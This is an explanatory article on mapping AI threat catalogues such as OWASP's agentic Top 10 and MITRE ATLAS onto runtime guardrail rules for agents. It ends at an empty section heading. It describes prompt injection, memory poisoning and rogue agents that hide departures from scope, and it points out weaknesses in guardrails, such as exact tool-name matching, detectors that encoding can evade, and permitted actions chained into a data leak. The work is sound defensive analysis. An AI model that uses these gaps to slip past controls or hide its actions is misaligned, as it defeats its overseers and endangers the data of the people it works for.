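# Turning AI threat catalogues into runtime guardrail policies: which risks can be blocked and which can only be governed

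## Threat catalogues, risk registers and runtime guardrails

A threat catalogue is a published list of ways an AI system can fail, cause harm or come under attack. A runtime guardrail checks what a running AI system is about to do, then allows, denies, delays or rewrites the action, or passes it to a person. Security teams often build guardrails from catalogues, especially for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools to do things like run a command, send an email or place an order.

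Such a list might include both "an agent runs a destructive command" and "supplier rankings should be fair". *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sets a requirement like the second for an imaginary purchasing agent. Only the first looks like a rule, because a command has a text, a sender and a moment before it runs, so a program between the agent and the machine can read the text and block the command. A team still has to define "destructive", since deleting a scratch folder is routine and deleting a customer database is not, but it can mostly do so in advance with lists of commands and protected machines.

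A supplier ranking gives the program much less information, only a column of names. Whether the order is fair depends on how the agent weighs price against delivery record, how the same supplier fared in other rankings, and what the company thinks it owes small bidders, which reasonable people disagree about. Koch rates the fairness requirement low for runtime enforcement and leaves it to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

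### The lists in use

Catalogues of attack techniques describe what an adversary does. The best known for AI is MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's aim at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has an identifier. For example, AML.T0051 is prompt injection (an attacker's text that a model treats as instructions), and AML.T0110 is the poisoning of an agent's tools.

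ATLAS grows so fast that its size means little without a release number. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. CyberDefenders' glossary page, *MITRE ATLAS*, puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques under the same 16 tactics, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training body, gives 170 "techniques", which presumably includes sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month, and much of the recent growth concerns agents and language models. A vendor's claim to cover half of ATLAS is therefore hard to assess unless the vendor names the release and says whether sub-techniques count.

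The entries also differ in kind. *SoK* (2026), which classifies how attackers construct prompt injections, places most of the ATLAS techniques for language models outside its scheme. It treats prompt injection as a delivery channel, "agentic resource consumption" as an attacker's goal, and discovering a model's system information as part of one stage of an attack. ATLAS numbers all of these in a single list, but they need different guardrail rules.

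Top-ten lists are shorter and rank what practitioners worry about most. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes several for AI, including one for applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) dates the newest edition of that list, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, to 3 August. SC Media lists the risks in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (more tools or permissions than the job needs), supply-chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which a system stores documents for retrieval), and careless handling of the model's output.

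According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps all ten categories from 2025, but reorders eight and renames one ("system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure"). The evidence behind the ranking also changed. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) describes checking the experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. From here on, "the OWASP LLM list" means the 2026 edition; where a study used an earlier edition, the text gives the year.

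A separate OWASP list covers agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced it on 9 December 2025, and its ten entries carry the prefix ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: hidden instructions turn the agent towards an attacker's goal.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse: the agent puts a legitimate tool to a destructive use.
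- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: leaked or excessive credentials let the agent act far outside its intended scope.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a plugin, package, model or tool server that the agent relies on is hostile or compromised.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent generates and runs code that gives an attacker control of the machine.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: false data in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions.
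- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents exchange messages without proper authentication, so an outsider can forge or intercept them.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault spreads and grows through a network of connected agents.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended scope, and may conceal that it has done so.

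The destructive command in the opening falls under ASI02, but it could also fall under other entries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of documented agent failures, labels each record with every ASI entry that the evidence supports. Its 451 records within the list's scope carry 964 labels, a little over two each, and only 101 have a single label. An agent that reads a poisoned web page (ASI01), uses a credential it should never have held (ASI03) and wipes a disk (ASI02) produces one incident under three entries. One well-placed check may therefore serve several entries, so the ten entries do not require ten separate guardrails.

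Broad risk taxonomies cover much more than security. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy of the same name, which sorts risks by where they originate: input, inference (the model's processing of a request), output, or "non-technical" matters. Within these four categories, it groups risks by dimensions such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database and taxonomy compiled through a meta-review of existing risk lists. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the version published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2026. Supplier fairness would fit much more easily in such taxonomies than in ATLAS, which is about attackers.

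Management and control standards describe how an organisation should run itself. NIST, the American standards institute, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, from the international standards bodies, sets out a management system for AI. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for agents from AIUC, a company in the young AI insurance market. Counting entries makes less sense for these standards, because each entry is a duty of the organisation. Koch points out that neither the NIST framework nor the ISO standards define a policy language, an action format or an execution model, so a company can satisfy them while its deployed agent has no meaningful runtime controls.

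### The risk register

Outsiders write threat catalogues for general use, while a risk register is an organisation's own record of the risks it believes it runs with its AI systems. Each row has an owner, a rating (usually likelihood and impact), a treatment and a next review date. For the purchasing agent, one row might cover orders to suppliers outside the approved list. The head of procurement would own the risk, which might be rated medium likelihood and high impact. The treatment would be a check before each order, with the next review in March.

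A catalogue entry such as "tool misuse" is too general to rate in a risk register. The team first has to write scenarios, which are concrete ways the entry could happen in its own system, and this step is easy to skip. The order to an unapproved supplier is one scenario under tool misuse. Another might be a duplicate order that the agent sends after a timeout, which a check against the supplier list would not stop.

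The risk register provides accountability by recording who accepted a risk, when and why. This matters most for risks that cannot be blocked automatically. Bagehorn and colleagues report that companies use IBM's Atlas in a similar way, as a starting point for discussion. A company goes through the risks, decides which ones its use case raises, and plans a response through tooling, human oversight or both. It can also record which risks do not apply, as evidence that somebody considered them.

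IBM's accompanying software, Risk Atlas Nexus, links risks to detectors and recommended actions. Detectors are programs that run alongside the AI system and flag problems such as prompt injections or socially biased text. Recommended actions, which IBM drew from the NIST framework, are steps for people to take. A detector can flag a biased sentence from the text alone, but it would need much more information to flag a biased purchasing practice like the one in the supplier example.

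### The parts of a policy rule

To become enforceable, a scenario has to turn into a policy rule: a statement of who may do what to which resource, under which condition, and what the guardrail decides. Koch writes a rule as a tuple of seven parts,

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

and illustrates it with the requirement that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.

| Part | Meaning | In the purchasing example |
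|---|---|---|
| a | the actor: a person, an agent or a sub-agent | the procurement agent |
| x | the class of action | create a purchase order |
| r | the resource or outside effect | the vendor record |
| φ | the condition or relevant context | the vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | the decision: allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite | allow if the condition holds, otherwise deny |
| ε | the evidence that the rule leaves behind | a signed trace of the decision |
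| o | the accountable owner | the procurement department |

The last two parts link the rule to the register, so that an auditor can later find out what happened and whom to ask about it. They don't affect whether the order goes through.

Filling in the table quickly shows what is wrong with "supplier rankings should be fair" as a rule. The actor is the agent, the action is ranking and the resource is the list of suppliers, but the condition, φ, stays empty. Any condition precise enough for a machine, such as "no supplier drops more than three places in a month", is a different and narrower requirement, and a grossly unfair ranking could still meet it. "An agent runs a destructive command" also leaves out which agent, commands and machines it covers, but a team that knows its own system can usually fill those gaps. Koch's criteria for distinguishing such cases include whether a machine can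 observe the relevant facts before the action and how much judgement the rule requires.

### The path of one tool call

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification for guardrails on agents, includes a worked example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. Suppose the agent's model generates an instruction to send a message to an external address.

The model cannot send anything by itself. It produces a request that names a tool, `send_email`, and its arguments, and a surrounding program, the host, carries out the request. The guardrail runs between these two steps, through a hook that the host calls before it runs the tool. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to a similar standard, describes the hook as a callback that passes along the tool, the arguments, the identity and the earlier turns of the conversation.

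In the next step, extraction, the host passes the guardrail a snapshot of the session, and the guardrail converts it into a fixed format with named fields for the actor, the action and the resource. The format includes the point in the agent's cycle at which the check takes place, the item being checked (here the arguments, with the recipient's address), the wider context, and facts about the tool such as its security clearance. Classifiers or data-loss scanners can add their findings at this stage.

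A policy engine evaluates the rule against those fields. In the example, the recipient is not one of the company's own addresses, so the engine returns "deny". The other possible verdicts are "allow", "warn" and "escalate". Microsoft's documentation leaves enforcement to the host, so the rule has no effect unless the host actually stops the email. Under the specification, the check fails closed, which means that an error in the guardrail also blocks the call. Finally, the guardrail or the host logs the request, the rule and the verdict, which supplies the evidence part of Koch's tuple.

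The engine keeps no memory between calls, so the snapshot must include any session information a rule needs. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token, which is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can distinguish these cases only if the host has tracked what the agent read.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose such hooks and how safety policies work through them. It is separate from Microsoft's specification, which has the same abbreviation.

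### Enforcement points

The tool call is one of several places where a rule can apply. Microsoft's specification lists eight points in an agent's cycle: start-up, user input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. Other controls operate outside the agent, in the operating system, the network or the service that issues credentials. The decisions a guardrail can make depend on the information available where it runs.

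| Enforcement point | Visible there | Usually out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the user's text, retrieved documents, earlier tool results | which tool the model will go on to call |
| Response | the model's answer or its proposed next step | what happens once somebody acts on it |
| Tool call | the tool's name, its arguments, the session context that the host supplies; afterwards, the result | what the tool does internally while it runs |
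| Operating system | processes, files and connections | the conversation that led to them |
| Network | destination, timing and volume of traffic | the content, where the traffic is encrypted, and its purpose |
| Identity service | which credential asks for which resource | what the agent has read or done earlier in the session |

Instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that sets out how a model should behave) do not belong in this table. Microsoft calls them useful but unenforceable. The model receives them in the same stream as user input and retrieved content, some of which an attacker may have written, and nothing forces it to obey them.

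A monitor's position affects which risks it can observe. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares its set of test attacks with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 LLM list and fifteen from an earlier OWASP taxonomy of agent threats. The set includes at least one attack for 11 of the categories, and for three more it covers only the part that the operating system can observe. These counts describe one test set, not the most that a monitor at that level could catch, but the three partial cases show that a category can be only partly visible from a given position. Work on agents focuses most on the tool call because, as Koch notes, a guardrail can still inspect an action there before it has any outside effect.

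### Three views on how to use a list

Practitioners disagree about what should happen between the published list and the running guardrail.

One view is that a team should turn every entry into a runtime check, because otherwise the team has only written the risk down.

A second view is that catalogues are best kept for awareness and review. This is close to the stated purpose of OWASP's own lists, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as helping practitioners improve and prioritise their security.

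The third view is that a team should start with a list of what the agent may do, rather than with the catalogue, and refuse everything else by default. The team would then use the catalogue to look for anything it forgot.

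## The case for turning every entry into a runtime check

Most of the people who argue for a check behind every entry work for companies that sell such checks. Palo Alto Networks claims mitigation coverage for all ten entries of the OWASP agent list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), Microsoft announces a free toolkit that it calls the first to address all ten with deterministic enforcement, meaning fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same input. Harrell (2026), director of product marketing at Cequence, names a product feature for each entry in *Mapping Cequence AI Gateway Controls to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Cequence's gateway sits between agents and their tools. The commercial motive is a reason to read these mappings carefully, but a security team with nothing to sell could make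 much the same argument.

### Why teams want a check for each entry

People in one company often mean different things by agent security. Harrell describes one team that means a prompt-injection filter, another a review of access rights, and a third a monitoring dashboard. A shared list gives them common names for ten problems. No single vendor chose the names; OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Harrell thinks a security team can use the list in a budget meeting as a checklist where every item "maps to something enforceable".

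The list can also expose a hole in a guardrail that seems to work. Bhavsar, DePriest and colleagues, in *From OWASP to Enterprise*, describe a large American bank whose prompt-injection guardrail reported low injection rates. Set against the injection scenarios that they attribute to OWASP, the guardrail covered about 2 of 10. Its training data consisted mainly of direct injections, in which a user types an instruction to override the rules, so it missed almost all the instructions that an attacker hid in a retrieved document or spread over several turns. Without an outside list, the bank would have had little reason to doubt its low numbers. (The article comes from Galileo, which sells agent monitoring, and does not name the bank.)

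Runtime checks also help auditors. Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping* links each rule in the toolkit's ready-made policy packs to at least one entry, and Microsoft recommends the table for security audits. Many rule names begin with the entry's code, as in `asi02-block-shell-execution`. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, the toolkit records each decision with the rule's name, the action taken, the time and a snapshot of the context. An auditor who wants to know what a company does about tool misuse could therefore search the log for `asi02` and read the decisions.

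Runtime checks can also let a central team set the rules. Microsoft complains that teams now embed rules in prompts, application code or the hooks of one framework, which leaves a company's compliance team with no standard way to set a policy for all its agents. OWASP wants its Agent Control Standard to make controls portable across frameworks. At the bank that Bhavsar and colleagues describe, developers build the agents and a central security team owns the controls, which it can change on a server within seconds without redeploying any agents. Harrell adds that the ten names can stay fixed while the rules under them change with each new attack technique.

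Finally, a runtime check can stop a command when the agent tries to run it, whereas a quarterly review of the risk register would come too late. Fixed rules also take very little time to check. Microsoft reports that the policy engine evaluates them in under a tenth of a millisecond. In a system of several agents, the whole check takes 5 to 50 milliseconds per message, mostly because of signatures and network delays, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. At either speed, a team that wants fifty rules has no strong performance reason to settle for five.

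### From ASI02 to a rule

ASI02, tool misuse, is a good test of the approach because it looks enforceable. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* paraphrases the entry as the abuse of an agent's authorised tools in unintended ways, such as leaking data through read operations. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of an attacker tricking an invoice-processing agent into emailing confidential documents to an outsider. But a team can't write one rule for the whole entry. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* counts seven attack patterns in OWASP's text, including tampered tool descriptions, hidden instructions in a document, and tools with more access than the job needs.

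Microsoft's three starter packs, for healthcare, financial services and general business software, contain 49 rules. Eleven carry the ASI-02 tag. Six of these apply only to that entry. They block shell execution (running commands directly on the machine), sending data out over the network, file deletion, destructive operations and database changes, and check for obfuscated content. The other five also apply to a second entry, such as the rule that keeps credentials out of the agent's output. The packs differ slightly. For example, only the healthcare pack has the file-deletion rule, and only the general business pack has the rule on database changes.

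The shell rule in Microsoft's tutorial shows how such a rule is structured. Its condition consists of a field (`tool_name`), a test (equality) and a value (`run_shell`). If the condition holds, the action is "block", and the caller receives a message that shell access is not allowed in production. A priority number, 97, sets the rule's place in the order.

Suppose the agent proposes a call to `run_shell`. The toolkit builds a record of the call and tests it against the rules, highest priority first. The shell rule matches, the engine returns a refusal with the rule's name and the reason, and the toolkit logs the call. Of the seven parts of Koch's tuple, the rule supplies the action, condition and decision, and the log supplies the evidence. The rule doesn't identify the actor, the resource or the accountable owner, so a team that wants those for its audit has to record them elsewhere.

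The rule matches one exact name, so a tool called `execute_command` could do the same damage and would pass. According to Microsoft, the toolkit's strict mode also blocks `execute_command` and `eval`. All three starter packs refuse any action that no rule permits, so they block a dangerous tool even if no one thought to list its name.

Other products implement the same entry differently. Bernstein's *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack* documents a guardrail with one detector per entry, a very literal version of this approach. Its ASI02 detector looks for fragments of shell commands in the arguments of non-shell tools. Microsoft's shell rule would miss those fragments, and Bernstein's detector would presumably ignore a direct call to a shell tool. Neither check would stop the invoice agent, which sends an ordinary email with an email tool.

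To stop the invoice agent, a team needs a rule specific to its own business. Bhavsar and colleagues argue that "this agent can use the CRM tool" (the customer database) is too loose, and that a policy has to specify the operation, the data and the circumstances. In their example, an adviser's agent may read the records of the adviser's own clients during an active session. It may send email only within the company and only from approved templates, and a person must approve any changes to customer records. They also show how the control server stores such a rule. The rule covers the tools `crm_update` and `crm_delete`, runs before the call, and denies it whatever its content. The email rule would have kept the invoices inside the company, however the attacker tricked the model.

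Rules about single calls still miss a large part of ASI02. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack. The agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel, and the toolkit will allow both steps because it does not detect when permitted actions combine to cause harm. Microsoft's own paraphrase of ASI02 includes this kind of leak through a read operation. Microsoft says it is building policies that evaluate sequences of actions.

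Harrell sees the same difficulty in four other entries: memory poisoning, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. In each, he writes, no action looks wrong in isolation. Cequence therefore scores an agent's behaviour over time against a plain-language description of its job. Harrell reports no test of how well the scoring works. He makes an exception of trust exploitation. There, he thinks the real control is a procedure that requires human sign-off before high-risk actions, and the gateway can only supply evidence for the review.

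### What the coverage tables count

According to the matrix that follows Microsoft's list of rules, all three packs handle six entries with direct policy rules and the other four (ASI-04, ASI-07, ASI-09 and ASI-10) through the toolkit's wider infrastructure, such as approval workflows and isolated execution. Microsoft says rules for those four would need runtime context fields that are not universally available, and leaves them to later versions of the packs.

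This explanation is sensible. A rule against forged messages between agents, for example, can't work unless the host program passes along whether the sender proved its identity. But the same page lists twelve rules tagged for those four entries, and all three packs include all twelve. Somebody may have added the rules without updating the matrix, or both parts may be right because the rules catch only a small part of each entry. Judging by its name, one of the ASI-09 rules targets urgent pretexts. A rule can detect pressure in a message, but not whether the person who approves the request has understood it.

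*Security Framework Coverage*, from Lakera, another security vendor, divides the work more openly. It lists up to three kinds of control for each entry: what Lakera's guardrails do at runtime, what its "posture" tools find by examining an agent's setup, and what the customer has to build into its own architecture. Every entry on the agent list requires some work from the customer. The table below shows the runtime and customer parts next to Microsoft's counts. "Deviation detection" is Lakera's check for dangerous departures from what the agent should be doing.

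| Entry | Rules with this tag in Microsoft's packs | Microsoft's matrix | Lakera at runtime | Lakera leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | 12 | direct rules | screens inputs, tool responses and tool descriptions; deviation detection | separating instructions from data; least privilege |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | 11 | direct rules | deviation detection; list of allowed and denied tools | tool scoping, input validation |
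| ASI03 Identity and privilege | 9 | direct rules | list of allowed and denied tools | identity and access management |
| ASI04 Supply chain | 4 | infrastructure | apparently nothing | vetting components |
| ASI05 Code execution | 4 | direct rules | deviation detection, tool controls | sandboxing |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | 8 | direct rules | screens retrieved content and tool responses | integrity of memory and sessions |
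| ASI07 Messages between agents | 1 | infrastructure | screens message content, if the customer routes it through Lakera | authenticated channels |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | 2 | direct rules | deviation detection, tool controls | isolation, circuit breakers |
| ASI09 Human trust | 4 | infrastructure | content moderation, injection screening | human oversight |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | 3 | infrastructure | deviation detection, tool controls | governance, decommissioning |

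The Microsoft counts add up to 58 because nine rules carry two tags. A rule's tag doesn't always match what the rule does. Eight rules are tagged for memory poisoning, but only two of them, a limit on the size of the context and a block on manipulating it, seem to be about poisoning. The other six concern personal data such as social security numbers, medical record numbers and card numbers. Keeping a card number out of an agent's context is worth doing, but it won't prevent an attacker from planting a false memory.

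Microsoft's own assessments of the toolkit conflict. Its compliance page marks all ten entries as "Covered" and lists approval workflows as the control for ASI-09. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, labelled an internal self-assessment, rates the toolkit only partial on ASI04, ASI06 and ASI09, and lists the lack of built-in approval workflows as a known gap under ASI09. It also has eleven entries, while OWASP's published list has ten. None of these pages reports how many attacks the rules stop.

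A tagged rule can also do nothing because it was never loaded. Microsoft warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, and the dashboard may still display the agent as "governed". The entry then has a rule in the repository and a tick in the table, but no effect on the agent. An auditor who works from tags would also need to check the logs of the running system.

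### A guardrail built for one entry

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source project from OWASP, is an attempt to build the best possible fixed checks for one entry. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as the reference implementation for ASI06. The tool sits between an agent and its memory store and screens everything the agent writes to or reads from the store.

Each item passes through a series of detectors. One checks fields that should never change, such as the user's identity, against a stored cryptographic fingerprint to detect any alteration. Others look for typical prompt-injection wording, leaked secrets and personal data, attempts to modify protected fields, and items of unusual size. OWASP's project page also lists a detector for rapid repeated changes. A policy file in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, assigns an action to each kind of finding: allow,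 redact, quarantine or block. The guard also takes snapshots, so an operator who discovers a poisoned memory can restore an earlier clean version.

The developers tested it on 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. It caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It missed a GitHub access token with 37 characters after its prefix, where the detector expected exactly 36, a Google key with 38 characters instead of 35, and a 58,913-byte block of data, slightly below the size limit of 64 kilobytes. The developers made the token lengths strict to avoid false alarms on random strings, and the project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, told Help Net Security that a later version would loosen them.

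Fixed rules are appealing because when one fails, a developer can find the exact line that failed and repair it the same afternoon. But an attacker can also read the rules and encode a secret so that no pattern matches it. The fingerprint check would still work, because any change to a protected value produces a mismatch. Gudur calls the present detectors a first layer. The developers chose the 40 attacks themselves and have not yet tested the guard against attackers who adapt to its published rules.

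The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 harmless samples are very few. Suppose the guard's true false-alarm rate is *p*. The chance that it handles all 15 samples correctly is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. To find the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 18%, since a guard with that rate would still pass this test one time in twenty. The rate is probably much lower, but to show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the developers would need 299 harmless samples with no false alarms, and the samples would have to resemble what agents actually write to memory.

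### When a model reads the policy

Fixed patterns can't express every rule a company has. The bank in Galileo's account first paid a consulting firm to write patterns, keyword filters and access rules for the OWASP entries. Bhavsar and colleagues report that each new attack variant required more code, that each new agent added work, and that the patterns could not detect attacks that depend on context, such as slow manipulation over many turns. Their account supports Galileo's sales pitch, but the inability to detect context-dependent attacks is a real limit of pattern matching.

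The alternative is to give a written policy to a language model and let it judge each case. Several products now do this. Endor Labs offers "AI Judged" policies alongside ordinary blocking ones. When an ordinary policy blocks an action, the agent gets a denial that names the policy's category and warns against working around the block, whereas under an AI Judged policy the agent sees the judge's reason. Google Cloud's *Best practices* describes a "semantic governance policy" that checks tool calls when a model proposes them, but not ordinary conversation. It reads the tools' descriptions to do this, but cuts off a tool's description at 750 characters and a parameter's at 300, so a long list of exceptions in a description may be cut short.

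In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) have models write the policy as well. They work at Pure Storage, a data-storage company, and tested the method on two kinds of internal system there, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security operations centre, where analysts deal with security alerts.

In the first stage, a model reads developers' existing documents, such as product requirements and technical designs, and extracts the sentences that set security rules. It sorts each rule by whether it concerns inputs or outputs and whether it describes something permitted or forbidden. A second model checks the result, and the system attaches examples from the documents. One HR rule limits the agent to resolved cases from a particular portal, so a request for sales records is a forbidden input.

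In the second stage, the system turns the rules and examples into two prompts, one for a model that judges inputs and one for a model that judges outputs. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes. Once the prompts are in use, each model returns a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format, and ordinary software then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert. For example, a request to update an address in the HR system passes, but a message that contains somebody's actual street address does not.

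Both stages made many mistakes. To test the first, security engineers wrote their own policies for the two systems, and Kholkar and Ahuja measured how many of the engineers' rules each model found. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% in HR and 19% in security operations. The other three (GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) found between 3% and 18%. The engineers still deployed both policies after what the paper calls minimal changes. That is a little worrying, because a reviewer will notice a bad rule in a draft more easily than a missing one.

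To test the second stage, they gave the judges 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system, including attacks.

| Judge | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

These are the shares of correct verdicts. Each verdict was a choice between two answers, so the smallest model did worse than random guessing. All the models are now at least a year old, the tests were small, and the prompts favoured GPT models, as Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge. A current model would very likely do better. The bigger problem is that overall accuracy mixes two kinds of error. When GPT-4o got 27 of 100 HR inputs wrong, it might have let attacks through or blocked honest requests, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company.

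Some tools avoid the judge by turning a written policy into fixed rules. Adaptive's *Governance & observability* describes a generator that takes a written guardrail document and produces patterns for whatever a machine can check. The generator drops behavioural guidance that it can't express as a rule. A team that uses such a tool on a threat catalogue should compare the output with the original line by line, because somebody will have to handle the missing guidance by other means.

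### False alarms at scale

Even a much better judge can raise mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a month, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose too that the judge catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

- Harmful calls caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

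If the judge blocks whatever it flags, the company stops about 105 legitimate actions for each harmful one. Better recall hardly helps, because even if the judge caught all 100 harmful actions, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. To show at 95% confidence that the rate was that low, a team would need to run more than 31,000 harmless test cases without a false alarm.

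The same arithmetic applies to a fixed pattern meant to recognise attacks, but much less to a rule like "no email outside the company". That rule will also stop some harmless messages, but the company has decided to forbid all outside email and can tell its staff in advance, so they can plan around the rule in a way they can't plan around a judge's mistakes.

Defenders of model judges reply that a judge can escalate a call to a person rather than block it. Kholkar and Ahuja defend their accuracy figures this way, describing the judge as a first line of defence that passes ambiguous cases to human reviewers. A false alarm then causes a delay instead of a failed task. At two minutes each, the 10,094 alarms in the example would take about 336 hours a month, or the full-time work of two people. A bank might gladly pay for that, but the two people might not still be reading carefully after a hundred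 false alarms in a row. A tired reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes is close to the risk described in ASI09.

The reply is stronger if the judge checks fewer calls. Suppose fixed rules can pick out the 10,000 calls a month that send data outside the company or change an important record, and that all 100 harmful calls are among them. The same judge would catch 95 harmful calls and raise 99 false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms would be real, and a reviewer could check all 194 in less than a day.

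The weakness is the assumption that all the harmful calls are in that smaller group. In Microsoft's example of the leaked customer list, the group would probably include the agent's Slack post but not its database query. The judge would receive the post, but it could detect the leak only if the host program had also given it information about what the agent had read.

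## The case for keeping catalogues for awareness and review

Vendors now map their products to OWASP's agent list line by line, but OWASP has long advised against using its oldest list that way. That list, the OWASP Top 10, has ranked the security risks of web applications since 2003, and many companies treat it as a standard. In its guidance on the 2021 edition, OWASP calls the list primarily an awareness document because its entries are risks and "not necessarily easily testable issues".

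The guidance gives Insecure Design as an example. Suppose a web shop lets anyone reset a password by entering the account holder's date of birth. If the programmers built this feature without mistakes, a scanner that looks for programming errors would find nothing. *Insecure Design*, OWASP's text for the entry, says that even a perfect implementation can't fix such a flaw, because nobody created the control that the design needed.

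OWASP's other example is logging, where a tool that reads source code can detect that a program has no logging but may be unable to determine whether the program logs the events that matter. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, usually work in a test environment that companies monitor less closely than the real one. To find out whether logging works in practice, an assessor has to interview staff and ask for a sample of past incident responses.

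OWASP concludes that no tool can comprehensively detect, test or protect against its web Top 10, and it discourages claims of full coverage as "simply untrue". This does not directly refute what Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks claim about the agent list. But the same reasoning applies to entries like human-agent trust exploitation, where even Harrell considers a human procedure the real control.

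OWASP's table of uses rates the 2021 list as the "bare minimum" for code review, penetration testing and tool support, and as occasionally suitable for design work and unit tests. A team may therefore test against the list, as long as it also tests for more than the list covers.

OWASP still describes the 2025 edition as an awareness document, and Insecure Design is still on the list. Invicti, which sells a web scanner and would gain from saying otherwise, concedes that a few categories, most notably Insecure Design, are not directly testable. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* considers the list from the perspective of an outside tester with no access to the source code. Such a test centres on access control, injection and authentication, and normally excludes insecure design and logging. The other five categories are partly testable. For example, a tester can easily spot a badly encrypted connection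 but usually can't see how the server stores its data.

The way OWASP compiles its Top 10 also supports using the list for awareness. Hipolito (2025), in *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern*, reports that OWASP used test data from more than 2.8 million applications and a survey of over 220 professionals. According to Invicti, supply-chain failures and logging failures are on the list because of the survey, not test data alone. Test data mostly contain what testing tools can find, so a list based only on that data would tend to omit risks the tools miss.

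Aram Hovsepyan, a security metrics expert at OWASP, told Hipolito that he often sees questionnaires in which suppliers must state whether a product is "compliant with the OWASP Top 10". He compares this to planning a healthy lifestyle from statistics on causes of death. People can learn from the statistics that heart disease is worth worrying about, but not how far they should run.

### From a risk to a requirement

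OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) to anyone who wants a standard and calls it the only acceptable choice for tool vendors. OWASP describes ASVS as a basis for testing an application's technical security controls. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 5.0.0 dates from May 2025, and ASVS sets requirements that developers can use directly in code reviews, testing and procurement, whereas ISO/IEC 27001, a general security standard, sets controls for an organisation. NVISO bases its own application assessments on ASVS and considers it unwise to order or offer a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

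The Top 10 entry on logging and alerting failures shows the difference. A requirement as detailed as ASVS aims for would be that the application logs every failed login, with the account and the time. A tester can enter ten wrong passwords for a test account and count the records in the log. The application passes only if all ten are there, and a second tester would get the same result.

The requirement makes only part of the entry verifiable. The application could log all ten failures in a file that nobody opens for months. The assessor still needs interviews and past incidents to learn whether an alert reaches somebody who acts on it. A team that works this way splits one catalogue entry into a set of narrow requirements that a machine can test and a remainder that people have to review.

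### Standards that leave the mechanism open

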